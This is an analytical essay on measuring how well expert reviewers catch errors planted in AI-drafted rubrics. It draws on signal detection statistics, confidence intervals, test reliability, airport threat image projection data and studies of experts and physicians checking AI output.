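- z(p) converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A share p of the curve lies below that position, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.65) ≈ 0.39 and z(0.06) ≈ −1.55.
- d′ ("d-prime") is sensitivity, the distance between the average suspicion for wrong criteria and for sound ones, in standard deviations. At 0 the expert cannot tell them apart.
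- c is response bias. A positive value means that the expert is reluctant to object, and a negative value means that he or she objects readily.

Take two invented reviewers, Ada and Ben. Each reviews drafts that contain 40 wrong criteria and 200 criteria that specialists have confirmed as sound.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong criteria caught | 26 of 40 (65%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Sound criteria wrongly rejected or changed | 12 of 200 (6%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
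| d′ | 1.94 | 0.91 |
| c | 0.58 | 0.07 |

In a draft with one wrong criterion and 19 sound ones, Ada would make about one false objection and Ben nearly six. Somebody has to check each objection, or the rubric goes out with sound criteria that Ben has made worse.

The formulas can also help decide what advice to give each reviewer. If Ada became as ready to object as Ben and her sensitivity stayed at 1.94, she would catch about 82% of wrong criteria, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. Telling her to flag anything doubtful might be enough. Ben already objects readily, so the same advice would mostly produce more false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov report that quality-control inspectors often find fewer faults late in a shift, usually because their response bias has changed. They also describe radiologists who learned to look through all images with a low threshold, then look again at the suspicious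 ones with a high threshold. Rubric reviewers could try the same two passes.

Sensitivity alone can also mislead. In a talk on crowdsourcing, Ipeirotis (2011) described a worker who sorted websites into two categories, G and X, and marked almost everything G. He estimated that the worker recognized 0.847% of the X sites and mislabeled 0.053% of the G sites as X. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.89, almost the same as Ben's, but Ben catches 65% of wrong criteria and this worker would catch less than 1%. An audit report therefore needs to give H and F, or both d′ and c.

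An audit must apply the same rule to catches and false alarms. If any change to a faulty line counts as a catch, any change to a sound line must count as a false alarm, even harmless polishing. Counting only objections to a line's content is fairer in both cases. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted objections to papers without planted errors into confirmed issues, false positives and ambiguous cases, and specialists could sort objections to criteria without planted errors the same way.

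#### Limits of the formulas

d′ is independent of response bias only if suspicion follows a normal distribution for both wrong and sound criteria, with the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal standard deviations especially doubtful in some tasks, and yes-or-no answers cannot test them. Ratings can. If experts rate how confident they are in each line, the organizer can calculate catch and false-alarm rates at every possible cutoff and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong criterion looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. EduPanel reported an area of 0.77. Its catch and false-alarm rates of 44% and 10% give a d′ of about 1.13, which would imply an area of 0.79 if the assumptions held, so the two methods roughly agree there.

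Perfect scores are also a problem, because z(1) is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe one remedy: add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong and of sound items. An expert who catches 20 of 20 then has an adjusted H of 20.5 ÷ 21, or 0.976.

The expert accepts or rejects each line of a draft, so the organizer can count mistakes on both wrong and sound lines. But the expert could propose adding any number of criteria, so there is no total for calculating a false-alarm rate on missing criteria. The organizer can instead report the catch rate for deleted criteria with the average number of unnecessary additions per draft.

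A fixed checklist would restore the total. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* scored reviewers of 119 reports of medical trials on nine set points, eight of them items that a trial report should include. Two expert reviewers supplied the correct classification of each point. Early-career reviewers who used an online checklist classified 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer review. In a rubric audit, the expert could likewise check whether the draft covers dose, interval, other medicines and overdose. The checklist would make the audit easier to score but also easier to pass, because the expert would no longer have to think of overdose unprompted. It therefore suits an audit only if ordinary reviews use it too.

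### How many planted errors are enough?

Ada caught 26 of 40, but with another 40 errors of the same kind she might have caught 22 or 30. A confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. The simplest textbook method, the Wald interval, goes badly wrong with small samples. If an expert catches 20 of 20, it gives 100% plus or minus nothing. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend either the Wilson interval or one called the Jeffreys interval for small samples. The Wilson interval is

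(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed catch rate, n the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.65 and n = 40, it runs from about 50% to 78%. The next table shows how it narrows.

| Caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |
| 26 of 40 | 50% to 78% |
| 65 of 100 | 55% to 74% |
| 130 of 200 | 58% to 71% |
| 260 of 400 | 60% to 70% |

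Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. Forty are enough to show that an expert's catch rate is well below 100%, but not to rank experts whose rates are fairly close. If one expert catches 26 of 40 and another catches 32, the 15-point gap between their rates has a margin of error of about 19 points.

An expert can also get a perfect score on a short test despite having a substantial miss rate. An expert with a true miss rate of *m* catches all *n* errors with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For 20 errors, this probability is 5% when *m* is about 14%, so a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14% at one-sided 95% confidence. It takes 59 catches without a miss to bring that limit below 5%.

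With one error per altered draft and an equal number of untouched drafts, an audit with 40 errors needs 80 drafts, which take more than 13 hours to review at ten minutes each. The drafts can be part of the expert's normal work, so little of that time is wasted, but an audit of one person may have to run for weeks.

#### Errors in the same rubric are not independent

The intervals above treat each catch as independent. But when a rubric contains two planted errors, an expert who is rushing may miss both, and one who finds the first may become suspicious and search for another. In either case, the second error adds less information than one in a different rubric would.

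A common approximation of the equivalent number of independent errors divides the number planted by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of errors per rubric and ρ is the correlation between results in the same rubric. If ρ is 0.3, 40 errors planted in pairs are equivalent to about 31 independent ones, and 40 planted in groups of four to about 21, which is another reason to plant few in each rubric.

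The same problem arises when one expert reviews many errors or many experts review the same error. In EduPanel, 12 experts each reviewed the same 26 planted errors, which produced 312 results, but one obvious error could add as many as 12 catches. EduPanel dealt with part of this by bootstrapping its 12 videos. A bootstrap draws a new sample from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Because EduPanel resampled only videos, its intervals show how much the result might vary with other videos, but not with another 12 experts. An audit meant to generalize to other rubrics and other experts should resample both.

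Clustering does not always widen the interval much. In a test by Zubeldia and colleagues on 15 astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61.3% of 177 errors, plus or minus 6.6 points. They got that margin by resampling whole papers, and a simple calculation that ignores which paper each error came from gives almost the same margin. But nearly every paper had the same mix of error types and severities, and an AI system does not get tired or rush. Human reviewers probably vary more from one draft to the next.

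#### Split the results by type, severity and field

An overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors the organizer plants. Suppose an expert catches 90% of wrong thresholds and 20% of deletions. The overall rate is 72.5% if the organizer plants 30 wrong thresholds and 10 deletions, but 37.5% if those numbers are swapped, even though the expert's skill is the same. Reporting a separate rate for each error type avoids this problem, and the organizer can later weight the rates by how often each type occurs in natural drafts.

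Evidence from AI reviewers suggests these differences can be large. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, no system caught seven of the planted errors, all of them omissions. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 79.5% of numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 18.2% of citation errors. In machine-learning papers, the same setup caught at least 57.8% of citation errors, perhaps because the model's training covered that literature better. Most systems also caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. These percentages do not apply to human experts, but a cardiologist reviewing rubrics on skin disease may well have similar trouble with unfamiliar literature.

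The catch rate needs to be split by severity because an expert can catch most of the planted errors by fixing vague adjectives and still miss every dangerous dose.

Splitting 40 planted errors across six types leaves about seven of each, and the confidence interval for catching 5 of 7 runs from 36% to 92%. An organizer with only 40 errors should choose one or two comparisons in advance, such as wrong versus missing criteria, and treat any others as tentative.

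### Judging one expert or a whole pool

To judge whether a particular expert's approvals deserve trust, the organizer has to give that expert enough planted errors. The organizer can spread the errors across all the experts when measuring how well a project's review process works. Twenty experts with ten errors each give 200 results, which is enough for a useful average and some splits by error type, although not as precise as 200 independent results.

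The average catch rate reveals little about any one expert. An average of 65% could mean that all 20 experts catch about 65% of the planted errors, or that half catch 90% and half catch 40%. In the second case, finding and retraining the weaker half would help far more than changing the process for everyone. To compare individuals, the organizer should give them the same errors, or sets of errors that a trial has shown to be equally hard. Otherwise an expert can come last because they happened to get harder errors.

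A team's chance of catching an error can be higher than its reviewers' average catch rate, because reviewers can miss different errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best AI system caught 71 of 100 errors, while all the systems together caught 93. A project with two reviewers per rubric should therefore also count how often at least one of them catches the error and how often their final version keeps the correction.

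*Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, gives a rule for how many test items each worker should get, but the rule is meant to make the workers' combined estimate accurate, not to measure a catch rate. The workers estimate quantities such as prices. Each can answer *L* items, of which *k* have known answers. A larger *k* gives a better estimate of the worker's bias but leaves room for fewer items with unknown answers. In the simplest model, the error of the combined estimate is proportional to (1 + 1/*k*) ÷ (*L* − *k*), and the best *k* is close to the square root of *L*. For 100 items, the best *k* is 9, or about 15 if workers also differ in how erratic they are.

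Those numbers are enough when many workers' estimates are combined, because one person's remaining bias partly averages out. They are too low to certify an expert who approves rubrics on their own. By the same calculation as before, an expert who caught 9 out of 9 planted errors could still plausibly have a miss rate of 28%.

### Why did the expert miss it?

Even a precise catch rate does not show why experts missed errors. An expert may have overlooked the false number, not known the right one, run out of time, or considered the line and judged it acceptable. Each cause needs a different remedy, and in the last case the problem may be the seeded error itself.

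People often miss errors that contradict things they know. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, after the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 questions, 20 of which contained a false detail like this. They warned the students that some questions might be unanswerable and always included "can't say" as an option. The students still answered an average of 9.7 of those 20 questions as if nothing were wrong. Some of them may not have known the facts, since students in a separate test got only 69.7% of them right. In later experiments, paying for correct answers helped only a little.

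Expertise reduces such misses but does not prevent them. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) tested people on errors in their own fields. According to an article in The Conversation, biology graduate students sometimes try to answer when asked how many oxygen atoms water contains besides its two helium atoms, though they do so less often than history students. Someone who reviews a rubric is looking for faults and can take more time than a quiz allows, so the miss rates should not carry over to rubric review. But a specialist who approves a 2-hour dosing interval may still know that it should be 4 hours.

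#### Ask about the same fact afterwards

The most direct way for the organizer to find out is to ask the expert soon after the review, before revealing any planted error, "How long should an adult wait between doses of paracetamol?" If the expert answers 4 hours, a gap in knowledge probably didn't cause the miss. If the expert answers 2 hours or doesn't know, it probably did. The question should not show the altered line or hint that anything was wrong with it. The organizer should also ask about some criteria that are correct, so that experts can't take a question as a sign of an error. If experts may look things up during reviews, the organizer should first ask them to answer from memory, then let them search.

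When the planted error is a deletion, the question put to the expert needs to be more open. "What should an answer tell someone who has taken too much?" practically names the missing topic. A better approach is to ask the expert to list what a safe answer must contain, without the draft in view. If the list includes overdose, the expert knew it belonged in the draft but did not notice it was missing.

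An expert who answers correctly when asked might not have thought of the fact unprompted. A checklist might help that expert, while one who lacks the knowledge needs a reference or a colleague from another field. EduPanel reports an example of missing knowledge, in which a biology video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division and all 12 experts accepted the explanation in their unaided ratings. One wrote that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

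#### Change the time or the number of errors

Asking experts afterwards about the errors they missed cannot show whether they were careless or had too little time. To test this, the organizer can randomly assign some drafts the usual ten minutes and others twenty, with errors of similar difficulty in both groups. If experts catch many more errors with twenty minutes, lack of time was at least part of the problem.

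*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a comparable test of an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company accounts but could look up only a set number of lines. With no lookups, it caught none of the defects, with one lookup 32%, with three 48% and with nine 100%. Each setting had only 25 defective drafts, and there were no human reviewers, but the experiment shows that a limit on checking can cause misses in a reviewer that could otherwise find every error. Trust also reduced checking. When the researchers told the reviewer that the error rate was 3%, although it was really 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups. An organizer should therefore record how long experts spend and whether they open a reference, since an expert who finishes in three of the ten minutes allowed was not short of time.

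Varying the number of planted errors can also help show why experts miss them. *Memory and the Moses illusion* found that people caught false details more often when such details were common. If the same expert catches a much larger share of errors in drafts that contain more of them, and the errors are equally difficult, a lack of knowledge can't explain the misses in the drafts with fewer errors. Training is a less clear test. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a randomized trial with 607 reviewers at a medical journal and found that short training courses improved error detection only slightly. That could mean that ignorance was not the main problem, or that the courses taught too little.

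#### Check whether the seed was really an error

Finally, the organizer can show the expert the original and altered lines, unlabeled, and ask which is better and why. If the expert gives a reason for preferring the altered line, specialists who do not know which version is the original should judge the dispute. If they find the expert's view reasonable, the item should be removed from everyone's results, including those of experts who flagged the altered line. EduPanel's experts saw 34 manipulated scores, and the researchers excluded eight as invalid, for reasons such as unclear expert consensus or an error that could be spotted only with knowledge from outside the video. Because errors requiring outside knowledge were excluded, the study's 44% catch rate hardly measures specialist knowledge.

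The specialists should recheck every seeded error, including the ones the reviewer caught. Suppose Ada disputes six of her 14 misses and the specialists agree with her. Removing those six raises her catch rate from 65% (26 of 40) to 76% (26 of 34). But some of the 26 she caught may be just as debatable, and rechecking only the misses can raise her rate but never lower it.

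## Does catching planted items predict catching real ones?

An expert who catches most of the seeded errors could still miss many natural ones if the two kinds differ enough. Nobody seems to have tested this for rubrics. The best evidence comes from airports, which have used TIP on working screeners since about 2000 and can compare each screener's TIP results with their results on tests that use real objects.

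### How threat image projection works

As bags pass through the X-ray machine, the software occasionally adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software added an item. If it did, the screener inspects the image again without the added item, since the bag may still contain a real threat. If it did not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. A message also appears when the screener misses an added item. The system records every hit and miss. A screener's hit rate is the share of added items they catch, the airport equivalent of a catch rate.

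TIP works this way for cabin baggage. Screeners of hold baggage usually can't see the bags themselves, so their system can show a stored image of a whole bag, with or without a threat inside. The images without threats make it possible to measure false alarms as well.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was preparing to test TIP by 1995, when Fobes and McAnulty wrote its *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*. A 2000 Route Fifty news article, *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, describes the start of the national rollout, with 1,200 machines planned for 454 airports by the end of 2002. An FAA adviser said the idea was about ten years old but ordinary computers had only recently become fast enough for it.

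European law also covers TIP. In *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008), the European Commission called for a minimum and maximum share of bags with projected threats, and for regular changes to the image library so that screeners would not learn to recognize the images. The detailed requirements are secret. Later rules (European Commission, 2015) forbid any advance sign of a projected image and require the system to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. At many airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before returning to work.

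### How many test images make a score reliable?

The largest study of such scores, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 cabin-baggage screeners at one European airport from July 2015 to June 2019. A TIP event is one projected item and the screener's response to it. The software added an item to 2.9% of the images.

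The software picks items and bags at random, so one screener may get easier images than another. Buser and colleagues therefore asked how much of the difference between screeners' hit rates was real. In classical test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error e. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up too, and reliability is the true share of the total:

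reliability = σ²(T) ÷ (σ²(T) + σ²(e))

Reliability runs from 0, where the differences between people's scores are all due to chance, to 1, where they are all real. A common minimum is 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory training, the usual advice is at least 0.8 and preferably 0.9.

Nobody can observe true scores, so Buser and colleagues split each screener's events at random into two sets from the same period, calculated a hit rate for each set and correlated the two across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the average. Half a test is less reliable than the whole, and the Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

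r₂ = *k*r₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the existing test and r₂ that of a test *k* times as long. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises its reliability to 0.67. The formula was designed for standardized tests, whereas TIP shows each screener different images over several months, during which their skill can change. The formula's predictions still matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured directly, so they used it to calculate how many events each screener needs.

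| Half-year | Events for 0.7 | Events for 0.8 | Events for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2015 (first) | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| July to December 2017 (fifth) | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| January to June 2019 (eighth) | 189 | 324 | 728 |

Screeners averaged 345 events per half-year. In the last half-year, 53% of them had too few events for a reliability of even 0.7, and none had enough for 0.9.

The number of events needed doubled because of a ceiling effect. The average hit rate rose over the four years, and as more screeners approached 100%, their scores moved closer together. Random error also fell, but the real differences between screeners shrank faster. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have learned to recognize the pictures, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. The data don't show which. Buser and colleagues advise airports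 to replace the easiest items when the average hit rate gets close to 90%. An organizer who reuses seeded errors will have the same problem interpreting a rise in experts' catch rates from one audit to the next.

Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier found much lower reliability for cabin baggage in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). They correlated the hit rates of 333 screeners on odd and even days and got 0.19 for one month of data and only 0.33 for seven. Correlations between successive periods were somewhat higher, from 0.32 to 0.58. They did not correct for splitting the data, but the Spearman-Brown formula raises the 0.33 only to about 0.50. Among 74 hold-baggage screeners, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

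Hofer and Schwaninger suggest two reasons for the gap. The cabin screeners had practiced on the same image library for weeks and were already scoring close to the maximum. The hold-baggage library was harder and more uniform, with 64 bombs, each shown in eight bags that experts had graded for difficulty. The organizer of a rubric audit can copy that design by giving every expert the same altered drafts, with errors of graded difficulty.

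#### What this means for 40 planted errors

Forty TIP events would have had a reliability of about 0.50 in the airport's first half-year and 0.33 in its last. These figures don't carry over directly to an audit with 40 errors, because reliability depends on how much the people differ. If experts' true catch rates have an average of *p* and a standard deviation of σ, the number of independent errors each expert needs for a reliability of R is roughly

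*n* = (R ÷ (1 − R)) × (*p*(1 − *p*) − σ²) ÷ σ²

If experts caught 65% of planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between experts, each expert would need to review 21 planted errors for their catch rate to have a reliability of 0.7. If the standard deviation were 5 points, each would need 210. No published study gives the standard deviation among rubric reviewers, so an organizer would have to estimate it from a pilot.

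A reliable score can still be imprecise. The standard error of an individual's score is the standard deviation of the observed scores multiplied by √(1 − R). In the example with 21 errors, it is about 10 percentage points, so an expert's true catch rate could be 19 points above or below the observed one. The audit would still separate good reviewers from poor ones fairly well, but only because their catch rates differ so much.

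### Do TIP scores predict success with real objects?

A reliable score may still measure the wrong skill, such as spotting fake-looking pictures. Airports can check this with covert tests, in which people working for the airport try to get a real gun or knife, or a dummy bomb, through security. Buser and colleagues matched about 1,200 covert tests of about 470 screeners (the exact counts differ slightly within the paper) with the screeners' TIP results from the six months before and after each test. Their statistical model accounted for the type of object, the checkpoint, the machine and the test's difficulty.

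Screeners found the object in 79% of the covert tests, and those with higher TIP hit rates found it more often. For each standard deviation of TIP hit rate, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose by a factor of 1.48 according to the paper's text and 1.46 according to its table. If an average screener succeeds 79% of the time, one a standard deviation above average would succeed about 85% of the time, and one a standard deviation below about 72%. That difference is useful, but the difficulty of the test made a much larger one. The odds of finding the object in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest.

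TIP hit rates were also higher than covert-test hit rates. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a TIP score of 90% to find 90% of real threats, which are harder to detect on average.

The covert tests use real objects, but these are planted too. Colleagues choose the items and hiding places, and nobody knows how many weapons real passengers have carried through unnoticed. The study therefore compares an artificial test with a more realistic one. It also doesn't strictly test prediction, because the TIP scores include events from after each covert test. The quality-control team discussed the test results with the screeners, so a screener who failed may have been more careful for a while.

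A more serious problem is the lack of false-alarm data, since a screener who stops a lot of bags will do well on both TIP and covert tests. Buser and colleagues had only aggregate counts of bags rejected when no TIP item was present, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin data, screeners raised alarms on anywhere from 0% to 19% of ordinary images, so their readiness to object clearly varied. This variation may explain part of the link between TIP and covert test results.

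*Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018) mainly tested whether 72 simulated X-ray images on a tablet could predict how well US airport officers do their job. According to Buser and colleagues, the study also compared TIP scores with covert-test results and found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. A correlation of 0.31 means that TIP scores account for about 10% of the variation in covert-test results.

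Correlations will tend to be low if each person takes only a few covert tests. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' study took an average of 2.5 each, and could only pass or fail each one. A screener who finds 90% of objects has an 81% chance of passing two tests out of two, and one who finds 80% has a 64% chance, so even a perfect measure of skill would correlate weakly with the results. This may explain why Mitroff and colleagues found no correlation in their second data set, though TIP may also predict less well at some airports than at others. The larger study makes it fairly likely that the link is real, but it covers a single airport.

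### Images that look planted

Screeners sometimes recognize TIP images because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) interviewed nine screeners and then had 51 others rate 600 TIP images from their airport. The raters saw artifacts in 24% of the images, commonly items that seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or items at an odd angle to everything around them. In 26% of the images the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. The problems were far more common when the software projected the item onto loose things in a tray (65%) than onto a bag or suitcase (8%).

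The ratings couldn't show whether artifacts helped screeners find the items. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the 600 images, mixed with harmless ones. At least 20 screeners searched each image, so the researchers could compare its miss rate with its earlier ratings.

Items at an odd angle were easier to find, with a miss rate about 6.5 percentage points lower in the researchers' model. Roughly one image in six had this artifact, so without it the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7% to about 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the item before noticing that its position is impossible. These estimates come from existing images, which also differ in other ways. The researchers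 did not add or remove artifacts to test their effect.

Easy hiding places distorted the hit rate much more than artifacts did. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of uncluttered baggage, the hit rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Terrorists would probably choose a cluttered bag, so including many nearly empty trays makes screeners look better than they are.

An organizer who has removed odd phrasing from the altered lines should also check where the seeded errors are. A wrong dosing interval is easier to catch in a rubric of four short lines than in the fourteenth line of a dense rubric on drug interactions. If most seeded errors are in short, simple rubrics, the catch rate will overstate how many errors reviewers catch in the project's harder rubrics, even when every altered line looks natural.

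Artifacts could do more harm in a rubric audit than their 1-point effect at the airport suggests. Only some TIP images had them, and most of those images would probably have been easy to find anyway. In a carelessly built audit, every altered criterion might have the same telltale style.

### From baggage to rubrics

The airport results depend on each screener seeing hundreds of planted items in half a year. An expert reviewer may see a few dozen, which is too few to rank experts of similar skill. Collecting results over a year would help if the organizer keeps adding new errors and the expert's skill doesn't change much.

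The correct answer is also clearer at an airport. If the software projected a gun into the picture, the picture contains a gun, whereas an expert can have good reason to dispute a seeded error. Disputed items add noise to everyone's score, and they can lower the score of the most knowledgeable expert, who knows of an exception that the organizer overlooked. The airport findings therefore apply best to errors that can be checked against a reliable reference, such as a wrong dosing interval.

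TIP offers almost no guidance on missing criteria. The software always adds an item to the image, and the covert testers always put one in the bag, so screeners never have to notice that a bag lacks something it should contain. Noticing an absence may be a different skill from checking what is there, and an expert who ranks high at catching wrong criteria might not rank high at catching missing ones.

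An audit can test this by correlating experts' catch rates for wrong criteria with their catch rates for missing ones, but unreliable scores make any correlation look weaker than it is. Under classical test theory, the observed correlation is about the true one multiplied by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores' reliabilities. If both are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 will appear as 0.4, so an observed correlation of 0.4 doesn't show that the two skills are largely separate.

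It's also unclear whether experts' catch rates on seeded errors would overstate how well they catch real ones, as screeners' TIP scores do. Isolated seeded errors may be easier to notice than natural ones that follow from a mistaken premise, but a subtly altered threshold may be harder to catch than the vague wording common in model drafts. Experts could therefore catch seeded errors more or less often than natural ones, depending on the drafting model and how the organizer chose the errors.

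The rubric equivalent of a covert test would use natural errors. Specialists would examine a sample of ordinary drafts in detail, list the model's errors, and check which ones the reviewing expert had corrected. The organizer could then see whether experts who caught a larger share of the seeded errors had also corrected more of the natural ones. Scaling from the precision of Buser and colleagues' result gives an estimate of roughly 400 natural errors for an 80% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one at the airport. A large project might collect that many in a year, but a team with three reviewers probably would not.

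Until someone runs such a study, the evidence better supports using catch rates to compare reviewers than to estimate how many natural errors they find. Riz à Porta and colleagues similarly consider TIP hit rates suitable for comparing screeners but likely to overstate the detection of real threats. Suppose Chloe catches 34 of 40 seeded errors and Dan catches 22 of the same 40, with similar false-alarm rates. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, and the airport evidence makes it reasonable to give Chloe the rubrics in which a wrong criterion would do the most harm. Her 85% catch rate would not justify telling the people who use those rubrics that she removes 85% of the model's errors.

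## How often do experts catch errors planted in AI drafts?

Nobody seems to have published an audit of rubric criteria, so catch rates have to come from related tasks. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested how well a rubric finds errors in answers, not how well experts find errors in a rubric. The researchers planted errors in medical answers and had an LLM grade the answers against criteria for detecting such errors. Using the criterion for wrong diagnoses, the LLM flagged 27.1% of 118 answers with a planted wrong diagnosis and none of the originals.

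In the two closest experiments with human reviewers, experts caught 44% of the false scores attributed to an AI judge, and physicians caught about a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. In older experiments, peer reviewers caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors planted in human-written scientific papers.

### Experts who checked an AI's scores

The experiment in *EduPanel* is the closest in subject, because its AI applied a rubric. The AI scored 12 teaching videos, on topics such as cell division and Kepler's third law, from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria, including factual accuracy, topic coverage and pacing. The researchers planted errors in the scores, not in the rubric, so they tested whether experts notice that an AI has misapplied a rubric, which is a different skill from noticing that a criterion is false.

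The 12 experts came from universities in Taiwan and had at least an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. They first scored every video without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's score and reasons for each point, rated their agreement and could change their own score. Their instructions warned that "the assistant can be wrong—verify, don't copy", but nobody told them that the researchers had replaced some of the scores.

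Each planted score was at least two points away from the AI's real one. Of the 26 that the researchers considered valid, nine were too generous and 17 too harsh. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. On a five-point scale, a four-point error turns the lowest score into the highest or the reverse.

Some of the misses may be honest differences of opinion. The experts' unaided scores agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the AI's real score was 3 and the planted score was 5, an expert who had given the video a 4 had little reason to object. A wrong dosing interval leaves less room for opinion, so experts with a reference at hand might catch it more often.

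In other ways the task was easier than reviewing a rubric. The experts had already scored each video, so they could compare the AI's score with their own, whereas a reviewer who starts from an AI's draft has no independent version to compare it with. Planted errors were also common, since the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores. The paper describes replacing the scores but does not mention rewriting the AI's reasons to match. If the reasons stayed the same, an expert could have caught some errors by noticing that the reasons contradicted the score.

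One researcher set the reference scores after looking at the experts' unaided ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. This could have favored the AI, and it affects the 10% false-alarm rate, because an AI score counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference. But when the team used four other references, calculated only from the experts' unaided ratings, the area under the curve, which measures how well the experts separated planted scores from correct ones, stayed at 0.77 or 0.78.

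Experts changed their own score in 21% of the 312 cases where they saw a planted error, and in 17% of the 960 cases where they saw a correct score. The paper takes this as a sign that experts often recognize a problem without acting on it. But keeping one's own score is often the right response to a planted error, as when an expert who gave a video's pacing a 4 sees a planted 1. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors, or about 11 cases, moved toward the planted score and away from the reference. The low revision rate is therefore weak evidence that rubric reviewers would notice faults and leave them in place, since they edit the draft itself and any false criterion they leave alone stays in the rubric.

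On the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. A catch rate below 50% therefore doesn't mean that the experts would have done better without the AI. However, the improvement shrinks to 0.05 to 0.10 points when error is measured against the references that exclude the AI's comments. Practice may also explain part of it, because no control group rated the videos twice without the AI.

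The AI also made six errors of its own, where an unaltered score was more than one point from the reference, but the researchers left these out of the detection analysis. Six errors are too few to show whether catching planted errors predicts catching real ones, though the 12 experts gave 72 agreement ratings on them. The team has released its data, so anyone could check whether the experts who caught the most planted errors also objected most often to the AI's own.

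### Physicians who edited AI-drafted messages

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, was closer to rubric review in what the experts had to do. They received an AI's text, edited it where they saw fit and approved it for use. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the task. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation, and four of the replies contained significant errors:

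- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that took a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, gives an average miss rate of 66.6%. Only one physician corrected all four drafts.

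Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have changed something else and left the error in place. Anyone judging by a log of edits would have taken those physicians for careful reviewers.

#### What the physicians thought of the drafts

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians called the drafts helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance, 15 believed the drafts were safe to use and 14 considered them accurate. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one message containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who believed the drafts were safe.

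The physicians' answers are less careless than they sound, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, and a physician who overlooked the errors in the other four would have thought all 18 were good. But when a project asks its experts whether the AI's criteria are reliable, their confidence is weak evidence of the drafts' quality, since most of them won't know what they missed.

The survey cannot show that trust caused the misses, because 18 of the 20 physicians trusted the AI, leaving only two others for comparison. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That fits older research on vigilance, but testing it would require a second group with a different share of faulty drafts.

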